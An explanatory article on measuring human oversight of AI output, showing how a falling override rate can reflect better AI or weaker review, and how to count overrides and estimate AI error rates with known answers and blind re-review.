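# Comparing how often people override AI with how often the AI is wrong

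## Why a falling override rate can mean two opposite things

In human review of AI output, a person approves, changes or rejects an AI system's work before it takes effect. An insurer can handle claims this way, and a software team can handle code. A reviewer overrides the output by rejecting it or changing it in substance. The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers override, and any system that logs approvals and rejections can produce it with almost no extra work.

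Suppose an insurer's AI system drafts claims decisions and staff sign them off. Staff override 9.8% of the drafts in the first quarter and 4.2% a year later. The AI could be making fewer mistakes, or staff could have stopped reading the drafts. Both explanations fit the figures, but they call for opposite responses. The insurer can probably lighten its review if the AI has improved, but needs to fix that review if staff have stopped reading.

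Something close to this has happened in open-source software. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews, the share in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the share in which they approved the code rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. In the remaining reviews they only left comments.

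### Definitions and the formula

Learning anything about the AI's mistakes requires an independent standard, which is a way to judge whether an output is wrong without relying on the original reviewer's verdict or the AI's own. With such a standard, five quantities describe the whole arrangement of AI and reviewer.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| O | override rate | share of reviewed outputs that reviewers override |
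| e | AI error rate | share of the same outputs that are wrong by the independent standard |
| h | catch rate | share of wrong outputs that reviewers override |
| f | mistaken-override rate | share of correct outputs that reviewers override |
| e(1 − h) | missed errors | wrong outputs that reviewers approved, as a share of all outputs |

The rates are easy to misread because their denominators differ. The catch rate is a share of wrong outputs only, the mistaken-override rate is a share of correct outputs only, and the other three are shares of all outputs.

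The override rate follows from the rest. Every output is either wrong or correct. A share e is wrong, and reviewers override a share h of those, which contributes e·h. The remaining share, 1 − e, is correct, and reviewers override a share f of those, which contributes (1 − e)·f. Added together:

O = e·h + (1 − e)·f

In words: the override rate is the share of outputs that were wrong and caught, plus the share that were correct and overridden anyway.

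*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) also divides overrides into correct and wrong ones. The two rates h and f have a long history outside AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task, which means picking out real signals from noise. In signal detection, h is the hit rate and f is the false alarm rate. Researchers report the two together because either one alone is easy to make look good. For example, a reviewer can get a perfect hit rate by overriding everything.

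Catching an error does not always fix it. Overriding a wrong decision produces the right one if the only choices are to pay a claim or refuse it. But when a reviewer replaces a letter or a piece of code, the replacement may also be wrong, which the definition of h does not account for.

### The same override rate from better AI and from weaker review

Suppose the insurer's staff review 10,000 drafts in each period. At the start, the AI gets 10% of them wrong, and staff catch 80% of the errors but also override 2% of the correct drafts. The table compares this starting state with two possible states a year later.

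| | Start | Better AI | Weaker review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI error rate (e) | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| Catch rate (h) | 80% | 80% | 33% |
| Mistaken-override rate (f) | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong drafts | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Wrong drafts overridden | 800 | 320 | 330 |
| Correct drafts overridden | 180 | 96 | 90 |
| All overrides | 980 | 416 | 420 |
| Override rate (O) | 9.8% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Missed errors | 200 (2.0%) | 80 (0.8%) | 670 (6.7%) |

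A manager who watches the override log sees 416 overrides in one scenario and 420 in the other, a difference too small to notice. But in the first, 80 wrong decisions reach customers, less than half the starting number, while in the second 670 do, more than three times the starting number.

Reading the log more carefully will not help, because the formula is one equation with three unknowns, so endless combinations of e, h and f give 4.2%. In some of them, the AI improves while staff catch a smaller share of its errors. For example, if the AI's error rate falls to 6%, the catch rate falls to 55% and f is 1%, staff override 330 wrong drafts and 94 correct ones, which is again 4.2%. They miss 270 errors, so customers are worse off than at the start even though the AI has improved.

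An override rate may often fall for both reasons at once, because the AI makes fewer errors and people catch a smaller share of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) restates an old finding about automation, that the more capable an automated system is, the harder it is for a person to intervene reliably. The rare failures most need a practised overseer, but a person who mostly approves good work gets little practice. If that is right, the error rate and the catch rate will tend to fall together, and it would be a mistake to try to prove that only one of them has changed.

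Distinguishing between the two explanations requires an independent estimate of e, the share of drafts that are wrong. In the example, an estimate near 4% would point to better AI and one near 10% to weaker review. If 10% of drafts are wrong and staff override only 4.2%, then at least 5.8% of drafts are errors that got through, even if every override was justified.

Knowing both e and O is not enough to determine how accurate the final decisions are, as an example from Schoeffer and colleagues shows. An AI system makes ten yes-or-no recommendations, of which seven are right and three wrong, and a person overrides three. The error rate and the override rate are both 30%. All ten final decisions are right if the person overrode the three wrong recommendations, but only four are right if the person overrode three of the right ones. Final accuracy can therefore range from 40% to 100%, and a person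 who chose overrides at random would average 58%, worse than the 70% that the AI achieves alone. So whoever checks outputs against the independent standard should also record what the reviewer did with each one, so that the same checks can be used to estimate h and f.

### When the fall comes from fewer mistaken overrides

The override rate can also fall for a third reason, even if the AI and the catch rate stay the same. Reviewers who are new to a system may reject a lot of acceptable work because it looks unfamiliar or departs from house style, then stop doing so as they gain experience.

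This effect is small in the insurer's table, where it accounts for 84 of the 564 overrides that disappear under better AI, but it can be much larger. Suppose a nervous team starts by overriding 10% of correct drafts, with the error rate at 10% and the catch rate at 80%. Per 10,000 drafts, that gives 800 justified overrides and 900 mistaken ones, a rate of 17%. After some training, the team overrides only 0.5% of correct drafts, and the override rate halves to about 8.5%. Missed errors stay at 2.0% of drafts, so the training has only reduced wasted effort and any harm from mistaken overrides. Gaube and colleagues include that harm in their account of oversight, which at its most demanding has to reduce the risks that human intervention introduces as well as the risks from the AI.

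Reviewers can make fewer mistaken overrides either by getting better at telling good work from bad or by demanding stronger evidence before they object to anything. Demanding stronger evidence lowers both the rate of mistaken overrides (f) and the catch rate (h). A fall in f is therefore good news only if someone has checked that h did not fall too.

### The two common readings of a low rate

People usually take a low override rate as a sign that the AI is accurate or that reviewers are rubber-stamping its output, meaning they approve it without really examining it. Both interpretations are reasonable.

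A falling override rate can mean that the AI has become more accurate. If reviewers work as hard as before and the AI makes fewer errors, overrides must fall because there is less to catch. Developers do update their systems, and all four coding agents that Yu and colleagues analysed in detail received updates during 2025. A reviewer can also reasonably trust a system more after a long run of good work, much as a manager checks a proven employee less closely than a new one.

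The override rate can fall because people are rubber-stamping outputs, and the conditions they work under can encourage this. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions. Its briefing on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), treats a decision as in effect automated if the person accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. The briefing also gives reasons why people approve outputs they should question. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had the formal power to override it, but they had heavy caseloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare claims to find supposed overpayments, many employees processed debt notices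 without proper review while working under targets that rewarded the number of notices issued. Reviewers can also be afraid to override, because overriding a recommendation that turns out to be right is a visible mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore counts oversight as real only if overriding doesn't harm the careers of reviewers who are measured on throughput.

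Some reviewers agree with an AI because they have no way to judge its output. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes two risks that Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguished. One is automation bias, in which people stop using their own judgment because they believe the system is based on maths and data. The other is that people go along with a complex model's output because they cannot understand it. Training might help with automation bias, but it will do less for a reviewer who has no means of checking the output.

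It is hard to tell from the GitHub review records alone whether reviewers became habituated to approving AI-written code or the code got better. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, mainly because reviewers wrote fewer comments as they approved more of the code. Comments fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth to 0.79 in the latest. But better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, so improved AI would produce the same pattern. They also found that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the calendar date, which counts against software updates as the cause. This is stronger evidence, but half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, and each person's experience increases along with the date. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell while approval of AI-written code rose. This rules out reviewers becoming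 more lenient in general, but it fits improved agents and misplaced trust in them equally well. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the agents' code quality and that, if the agents got better, the rise in approvals was rational.

### Why a fixed threshold settles nothing

An override rate below a set threshold doesn't by itself show that people are relying too much on the AI. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI*, a guide for organizations, suggests that a consistent rate below 5% may indicate rubber-stamping where some disagreement is expected, but it also says the AI might just be very accurate.

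That concession means the threshold fails as a test. Both of the insurer's later states have an override rate of 4.2%, so the alarm would sound for both the team that misses errors in 0.8% of drafts and the team that misses them in 6.7%. It would also sound permanently for perfect reviewers of an AI system that is wrong 1% of the time. Yet it would stay silent if a system were wrong 30% of the time and its reviewers overrode 6% of its outputs, although at least 24% of all outputs would be errors that someone approved. A threshold also gives reviewers a reason to override correct work in order to stay above it, which raises f without helping anyone. Similarly, Ahn (2026) points out in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* that a high rate of correction does not by itself show that oversight is good.

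ThinkTech recommends comparing the current override rate with a baseline from early deployment, when reviewers were more vigilant. This is better than applying one number everywhere, because it allows for differences between kinds of work. But it still compares one override rate with another, and the AI may have changed since the baseline.

### Setting the override rate against a measured error rate

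It is better to compare the override rate with the AI's own error rate, as at least one recent framework proposes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out conditions for effective human review where AI systems write, defend and test software, and gives measurable indicators for each. The indicators for vigilance are the share of deliberately planted faults that reviewers catch over time and the override rate compared with the machine's measured error rate. Ghanem notes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing, even if the process document says otherwise.

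This holds only if the operator has seen enough outputs. With an error rate of 0.1% and 200 outputs, there is about an 82% chance that none was wrong, so a record of no overrides would be unremarkable. Ghanem gives no rule for how large a gap between the two rates should cause concern in cases between the extremes. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment, so the indicator is a reasoned proposal that still needs testing.

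Organizations may already hold some of the ingredients. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's guidance on auditing AI, expects a log of overrides with the reasons for them. As a separate item it expects a documented test of the AI's accuracy, including the sampling method, the sample size and the tolerable rate of error. Someone has to bring the two together, for the same outputs and the same period. In order, the work is as follows:

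1. Decide what counts as an override, and apply that definition unchanged in every period.
2. Choose an independent standard, such as cases with known answers, a second assessment by someone who has not seen the first reviewer's decision, or what later happened in the case.
3. Draw the cases to check at random, from approved and overridden outputs alike.
4. Judge each case against the standard, and only then look up what the original reviewer did with it.
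5. Estimate the AI error rate, the catch rate, the mistaken-override rate and the missed errors, with a margin of uncertainty for each.
6. Repeat the measurement in later periods and set the trend in errors beside the trend in overrides.
7. Decide whether to lighten the review, repair it or leave it alone, and have someone other than the original reviewers check the measurement behind that decision.

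## Counting overrides so that the rate stays comparable over time

An override rate depends on what an organization counts as well as on what its reviewers do. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, runs commands and edits files on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked permission by default before many of these actions, and it can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users rejected 3% of the permission prompts but 39% of the plans. If an organization counts both together and prompts make up 95% of the total, the combined override rate is 4.8%. If prompts make up 80%, the combined rate is 10.2%, even though the rejection rates for prompts and for plans haven't changed.

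### The unit

Anthropic takes the 3% as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex. Its experiment with paid testers supports this, since they approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. But Anthropic also notes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A plan gives people much more to disagree with, so the two rates alone don't show how much more carefully users review plans.

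People seem to object a lot at the planning stage. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. Asking to begin work after finishing a plan made up 0.1% of all agent actions, but it was the last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. (A turn is one user message and everything the agent does in reply.) A log that records only command prompts would miss these objections.

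Whole sessions make a poor unit because their length varies. If someone rejects 3% of prompts, independently of each other, about 46% of sessions with 20 prompts will contain at least one rejection. A software update that halves the number of prompts per session would cut that to about 26%, even if the person still rejects 3% of prompts. Averages per session have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, which could reflect better work by Claude, less attention from staff or shorter sessions.

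The best unit is usually the smallest thing that a reviewer decides on and that can be judged right or wrong against the independent standard. For the insurer, that is the decision on a claim. For a coding agent, a finished change to the code is probably better than a single command, because it's hard to say how a command that lists files could be wrong.

### The denominator

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of reviewed outputs, and many outputs are never reviewed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code can read and search files without asking, and that users can add rules to allow other actions without being asked. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started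 with permission prompts switched off.

Suppose a programmer is asked to approve each of 1,000 commands and rejects 30 of them, or 3%. They then write a rule that automatically allows 600 routine commands, including 6 they used to reject. They now reject 24 of the remaining 400, which is 6% of the commands they see but 2.4% of all 1,000. The rule has doubled the rejection rate per prompt and cut the rate per command by a fifth, although the programmer judges the commands they still see exactly as before.

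An organization should therefore publish the override rate together with the share of outputs that people reviewed, and measure the AI error rate (e) on the reviewed outputs. It needs a separate estimate of e for the unreviewed outputs, because no reviewer will catch the errors there.

It can be hard to tell which outputs a person reviewed. Anthropic had its model Claude judge from transcripts whether a human was involved in each action that customers' agents took. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Approval logs can also overstate review, because they record that a prompt appeared and someone clicked, even if that person didn't read it.

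### What counts as an override

People step in for many reasons unrelated to errors. When Anthropic grouped the reasons for interrupting Claude Code, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive, and 5% were because the user had changed the requirements.

Researchers define corrections differently. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann and colleagues include cases where a user supplies missing context or changes their mind about the task, for example by deciding to skip the tests after all. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded sessions, counts a change of direction only if the agent's actions led to it, and leaves out information the agent could not have had. Under the broader *SWE-chat* definition, users pushed back in 45.7% of Claude Code turns and interrupted 4.5%, for a total of 50.2%. A team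 that switched to the stricter definition could report a lower rate from the same conversations.

Labelling also adds error. Two of the *SWE-chat* researchers agreed in 85 of 90 cases on whether a message was pushback, but the language model that labelled the full dataset matched the agreed human labels only 79% of the time. A different labelling model could easily change the rate by several percentage points, so anyone who replaces the model should also relabel the messages from earlier periods with the new one.

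For the insurer, a written rule might look like this:

| What happens to the draft | How to count it |
| --- | --- |
| The reviewer rejects it | Override |
| The reviewer changes the outcome, the amount or the stated reason | Override |
| The reviewer fixes spelling, tone or layout | Approval, with a note of the minor edit |
| The reviewer changes the outcome because of a fact the AI could not have known | Override, with "new information" as the reason |
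| The reviewer puts it on hold | Pending, then whatever the reviewer finally decides |
| The reviewer passes it to a senior colleague | Whatever the colleague decides, with a note of the escalation |
| The reviewer withdraws an approval before it takes effect | Override |
| Someone reverses the decision after it has taken effect | Approval, with the reversal kept as evidence of a possible error |

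Some of these choices could reasonably be made differently, but the independent standard has to use the same ones. If an override prompted by a new fact is counted, whoever checks the draft must also judge it in light of that fact. Otherwise a justified override will be recorded as a mistaken one.

If hard cases sit on hold for weeks, the latest quarter's override rate will look unusually low until they close. The insurer can avoid this by calculating each quarter's rate the same number of days after the quarter ends, say 60, and reporting how many cases are still open.

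### Overrides that leave no log entry

A reviewer who dislikes a draft can close it and write their own, and the log may then show neither an approval nor a rejection. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Much of that intervention can happen outside any approval prompt.

Baumann and colleagues found such overrides by replaying each edit in order, marking every line the agent added, and checking which of those lines were in the version the developer saved to the project's history. Developers had deleted about 30% of the agent's code. The researchers checked 100 of these deletions by hand, and in 92 of them the code did not come back in any form, so most were not just code that had moved. But deletion doesn't prove that the code was wrong, since people also discard experiments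 and code they no longer need.

Their method still misses the strongest kind of rejection, because when a developer abandons the agent's work altogether, nobody saves the session log for the dataset. A language model rated the success of the sessions in the dataset at 73.2 out of 100 on average. If 20% of all sessions were missing because they had been abandoned, and each deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 58.6.

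Hospitals have faced a similar problem with software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, studied 2.7 million alerts at a hospital in Seoul, where the warning appeared beside the prescription and required no click. They inferred overrides from what the doctor did next. For instance, they counted a dose alert as overridden if the doctor left the dose unchanged. By this method, doctors overrode 61.9% of alerts. The definition is crude, because a doctor who kept two interacting drugs but ordered extra blood tests would still count as overriding the alert. The counting method can also change the rate a lot. In a Seoul emergency department, a count from medical records gave a far higher override rate than an earlier count from logs.

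The insurer can find most hidden overrides by starting from the list of drafts the AI produced instead of the decisions staff logged. Each draft should have a recorded outcome. If one doesn't, someone should compare it with the letter the customer received. Drafts that nobody can match to a letter belong in a separate category, because leaving them out would also leave out any that staff rejected.

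### Automatic decisions in the log

Logs often mix human decisions with automatic ones. Anthropic's documentation for monitoring Claude Code describes a field that records whether each permission decision came from the settings, a script or the user. The field also distinguishes a user who chose "No" from one who dismissed the prompt without answering, though both count as rejections.

A team can easily miscount even with this field. When a user at the command line approves a command and asks not to see that prompt again, the log records one human approval and marks later matching commands as automatic. In sessions that run without the interactive interface, the log records every later match as a human approval, so one click could look like hundreds of careful reviews. Version 2.1.216 moved some events, such as failed permission requests, out of the category for users who chose "No". A team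 that tracked only that category could have seen rejections fall on the day it upgraded.

In a related change to OpenAI's coding agent Codex in March 2026, *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly* (gabec-openai, 2026) labeled approvals by an automated reviewer separately from approvals by users. For each decision, an organization should record the software version, the permission setting, and who or what decided.

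### When the rate moves but the AI and the reviewers have not changed

New defaults can change which decisions reach people. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans start in auto mode unless someone has set a different default. In auto mode, an automated classifier checks actions in place of the user, and manual approval returns only if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The prompts that people still see in auto mode therefore come mostly from sessions where the classifier has repeatedly blocked actions, so a rejection rate from before that date is not comparable with one from after it.

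Comparing figures that a company published at different times is also risky. Anthropic had earlier reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, so rejections appear to have fallen from 7% to 3%. The fall may be real, but the models and users' permission rules changed in between, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it counted rejections the same way both times.

One form of intervention can also replace another. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Someone who counted only rejected prompts would conclude that oversight was falling, while someone who counted only interruptions would conclude that it had nearly doubled. Anthropic's interpretation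 is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, but the figures compare people with different amounts of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start. They may also take on harder tasks that need more input. Neither figure measures how many errors people caught. An organization that wants to track oversight through such a shift should count the share of tasks in which a person overrode the AI in any way, and also report each type of override separately.

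Changes in routing can lower the rate as well. If the insurer starts sending its most difficult claims to specialists without an AI draft, the AI will draft only the easier claims, and staff will override a smaller share of its drafts. Both O and e will fall, even though the AI is no better at any given claim.

A similar uncertainty affects *SWE-chat*. The share of agent-written code that developers kept rose from 44.3% in the April 2026 release to 59.4% in September. But the number of software projects also grew from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions that used Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. Agents may well have improved, but the two samples differ too much to tell by how much.

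In the most extreme case, researchers use a formula instead of a human reviewer to determine what counts as an override. Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, reported that the override rate for AI diagnoses fell from 87.64% to 33.29%, but no clinician made any of these decisions. The researchers had a language model write diagnoses for 6,689 old hospital cases, then scored each diagnosis on its length, its similarity to the diagnosis on record and the model's stated confidence in it. They counted any score below a threshold as an override, and adjusted the weights and thresholds until far fewer diagnoses fell below.

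For diagnoses that the model had rated as moderately transparent, the final formula was 0.6 × confidence + 0.3 × similarity + 0.1 × length, with a threshold of 0.65. A diagnosis that scores 0.8, 0.3 and 1.0 gets 0.67, so the formula accepts it. With a threshold of 0.70, the same diagnosis would be an override. The formula also uses the recorded diagnosis, which a clinician would not have when deciding whether to trust the AI. The fall in overrides is a result of tuning. Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues plan to compare their results with real physicians' overrides, but until they do, the fall can't be used to judge whether clinicians would trust the system more.

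### Fixed definitions and a fixed mix of cases

The first remedy is to write the definitions down and keep them fixed. If one has to change, the organization should recount earlier periods under the new definition. If the old records don't allow that, it can count under both definitions for a quarter and mark the change on the chart. The chart should also show when defaults or routing changed.

The second is to report the rate for each type of case, because rates can differ greatly between types. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts, most of them from older rule-based systems. In one of those studies, doctors overrode 28.6% of alerts about duplicate drugs but 85.0% of alerts about drugs outside the preferred list. A hospital's overall rate could rise or fall just because one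 kind of alert became more common.

With rates by type, the insurer can calculate what its overall rate would have been if the mix of work had stayed the same. Suppose its claims are either simple or complex:

| | Start: drafts | Start: overrides | A year later: drafts | A year later: overrides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple claims | 4,000 | 80 (2%) | 8,000 | 160 (2%) |
| Complex claims | 6,000 | 900 (15%) | 2,000 | 260 (13%) |
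| All claims | 10,000 | 980 (9.8%) | 10,000 | 420 (4.2%) |
| All claims, at the starting mix | | 9.8% | | 8.6% |

The adjusted rate is the average of each type's current override rate, weighted by that type's share of the fixed mix. Here the fixed mix is the starting one, 40% simple and 60% complex, so the adjusted rate a year later is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 13% = 8.6%. The raw rate fell by 5.6 points, but the adjusted rate fell by only 1.2. The other 4.4 points come from the easier mix of work.

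The size of the adjusted fall depends on which mix the insurer chooses. With the later mix of 80% simple and 20% complex, the rate would have fallen by only 0.4 points, from 4.6% to 4.2%. Either mix is defensible, but the insurer should pick one in advance and keep it. It must also apply the same weights to the AI error rate. If the AI makes more mistakes on complex claims, its raw error rate will also have fallen as the mix shifted toward simple claims, and comparing an adjusted override rate with a raw error rate would make reviewers look more vigilant than they are.

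Reweighting works badly when a type of work has become rare. If only 40 complex drafts remained and staff overrode 5 of them, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5.5% to 26%, and that uncertain estimate would get 60% of the weight. Combining similar types or pooling several quarters works better in that case. A type of work that did not exist at the start has no baseline and needs its own series.

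The types should be based on facts known before the AI does anything, such as the size of the claim or the kind of policy. If the AI sorts cases by its own confidence, a new version may sort them differently, and "complex" would no longer mean the same thing. Even with stable types, the claims in each type can get easier over time, so it helps to check occasionally that a typical complex claim still resembles those from the first year.

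## Measuring AI errors with known answers and blind re-review

An organization can measure the AI error rate by having auditors check a sample of outputs against known answers. It can also use blind re-review, in which auditors judge each sampled case again without seeing what the AI or the reviewer decided. With either method, the auditors need a definition of an error before they look at the sample.

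### Defining an error before looking at the cases

Auditors who work out the definition of an error as they go are likely to adjust it to fit the outputs they are reviewing, and different auditors will adjust it differently. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, avoided this when they studied prescribers who overrode warnings about patients with weak kidneys. Six clinicians wrote criteria for a justified override, tried them on 50 randomly chosen cases and revised them until they agreed on more than 90%. Reviewers then judged the main sample of 289 overrides without knowing how often each prescriber overrode warnings.

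A group's override rate may not show how often its overrides are justified. The most frequent overriders rejected 95.0% of warnings and the comparison group rejected 78.9%, but the share of overrides that were justified was nearly the same, at 28.4% and 31.6%.

A clear definition can still measure the wrong thing. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that the "ground truth" in a dataset is often a convenient stand-in for what people care about. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a US healthcare algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm passed over many Black patients who needed extra care. An audit that compared its predictions with actual spending would have missed the problem. Similarly, the insurer's auditors should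 check whether the policy covers a claim rather than what claims staff usually decide.

Errors also differ in severity. The radiologists who re-read CT scans for *Subspecialty Second-Opinion in Multiple Myeloma CT* graded each discrepancy with the original report as absent, unimportant or important, and gave examples of each grade in advance. The insurer could use a scale that matches its rule for counting overrides:

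| What the auditor finds in the draft | Grade | Counts toward e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The outcome, amount and stated reason all follow from the policy | Correct | No |
| Only the spelling, tone or layout is wrong | Cosmetic fault | No |
| The outcome is right, but the reason is wrong or the amount is off by less than 5% | Minor error | Yes |
| The outcome is wrong, or the amount is off by 5% or more | Serious error | Yes |
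| The file doesn't contain enough to decide | Undecided | Reported separately |

Serious errors need their own rate, because the total can fall from 10% to 6% while serious errors rise from 1% to 2%.

The rule for scoring undecided cases can affect an error rate more than any other part of its definition. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) analyzes a 2023 test in which firearms examiners judged whether bullets came from the same gun. In the three difficult comparisons, the bullets came from different guns. Of the examiners' 840 answers, 161 wrongly declared a match, 272 correctly ruled one out and 407 were inconclusive. The error rate is 19% if inconclusive answers are acceptable, 37% if they are left out and 68% if they count as errors. The test provider accepted them because they were the most common answer. An AI system that can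 refer cases to a human raises the same problem, since a new version that refers more of its hard cases will look more accurate.

### Checking against known answers

Some work has an answer that nobody needs to argue about. Programmers can run tests on code, a proof checker can verify every step of a proof, a laboratory can test whether a patient had the infection that an AI diagnosed, and an insurer can recalculate a payment from the terms of the policy. When such a check exists, it's usually better than another opinion.

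Ghanem argues that such checks are weak because they cover only some kinds of error. A program that scans code for faults finds only the kinds it was built to find, and will miss most mistakes about who is allowed to do what. A proof shows that software meets its written specification, but the specification may be wrong. Tests that an AI writes for its own code mainly confirm that the code does what the AI wrote it to do, so someone else should write them, preferably from the requirements. If reliable tests show that 3% of code changes are broken but can't detect security mistakes, e is at least 3%.

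An organization can also give the AI old cases with settled answers, such as claims that a court decided. The test is easy to repeat, but its result applies to current work only if the old cases are as hard as the new ones and the AI hasn't seen them in training. Firearms testing shows the risk of using easy cases. According to Scurich and Albright, error rates on the same provider's tests are generally 1% or less, and the company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. Lawyers still cite those rates in court as evidence of examiners' skill.

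Known answers are probably more useful for testing the auditors. The Houston Forensic Science Center slips mock cases into its examiners' routine work so that they don't know when they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 such cases. The center recorded no unsatisfactory results, but examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. The insurer could likewise plant cases in its auditors' work to learn how many errors they miss and how many correct drafts they flag.

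### What happens when the checker can see an earlier answer

Much of the work people give AI has no known answer to check it against, so someone has to judge it again. People, even experts, tend to repeat an earlier answer if they can see it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to categories in BI-RADS, a standard system for describing breast images. Each mammogram had a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The numbers of radiologists below come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

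| Experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This matters for an audit, which is meant to find the cases where the AI is wrong. In those cases, even the best readers were right less than half the time.

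The size of the effect may not carry over to real work. Sánchez notes that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. But other experiments that Sánchez reviews found similar effects. In one, ten British breast-screening readers looked at cancers that an AI had failed to flag. They detected a median of 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it, so the absence of a warning can mislead people too. In another, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. That suggests hiding the source of an answer isn't enough, so where possible, auditors should make their own judgment before they see the answer.

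A colleague's decision similarly sways reviewers. Scurich and Albright cite the only study of how verification works in firearms casework, which found that the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. For example, if 10% of informed checks ended in disagreement, about 36% of blind ones would. Nobody knew the true answers in these cases, so some of the extra disagreements may have been new mistakes by the second examiner.

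The effect was much smaller in English breast screening, where two people read each mammogram. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analyzed the records of 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if blind to that decision and 33.0% if not. When the first reader did not want a recall, blinding made almost no difference. Blinding also had no clear effect on the number of cancers found. Most centers either always blinded the second reader or never did, so other differences between centers may explain part of the result. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch program that did not arbitrate disagreements. Its sensitivity was 83% with blind second readings and 76% without, but blind reading also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

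So the benefit of blinding ranges from slight to very large, and an organization can't know in advance how much blinding will help with its own auditors. Since it only has to blind a sample of cases, it might as well do so.

### The blind re-review procedure

For the insurer, a blind re-review could work like this:

1. Someone who won't judge any cases prepares the files. They remove the AI's draft, the reviewer's decision and anything that reveals either, such as the letter to the customer. They also check that no auditor gets a case they have handled before.
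2. The same person mixes in cases with known answers that look like all the others.
3. Two auditors separately decide each case from scratch. They record the outcome, the amount, the reason and how sure they are.
4. The preparer locks those judgments, then shows each auditor the draft to grade against the written criteria, without saying whether a person or an AI wrote it. Mixing in some drafts written by staff makes this harder to guess.
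5. An adjudicator, who doesn't know what the original reviewer decided, settles any disagreements between the auditors. The adjudicator also rechecks a random sample of the cases on which they agreed.
6. Once the verdicts are final, the preparer looks up what the original reviewer did with each draft.

Each part has a precedent. In the multiple myeloma study, a medical student removed the original reports and kept scans away from radiologists who had already worked on them. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes how the Houston center hides the first examiner's notes and conclusions from the second. A manager documents the examiners' conclusions before the two discuss them. If they talked first, one might persuade the other before anyone recorded a disagreement.

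Blinding can also fail if reviewers can see the original decision. The second readers in the English screening program could have found the first reader's opinion in the paper notes, though they rarely had time to look. A simple check is to ask auditors to guess the original decision. If they guess right more often than their own judgment of the case would explain, the files probably reveal it.
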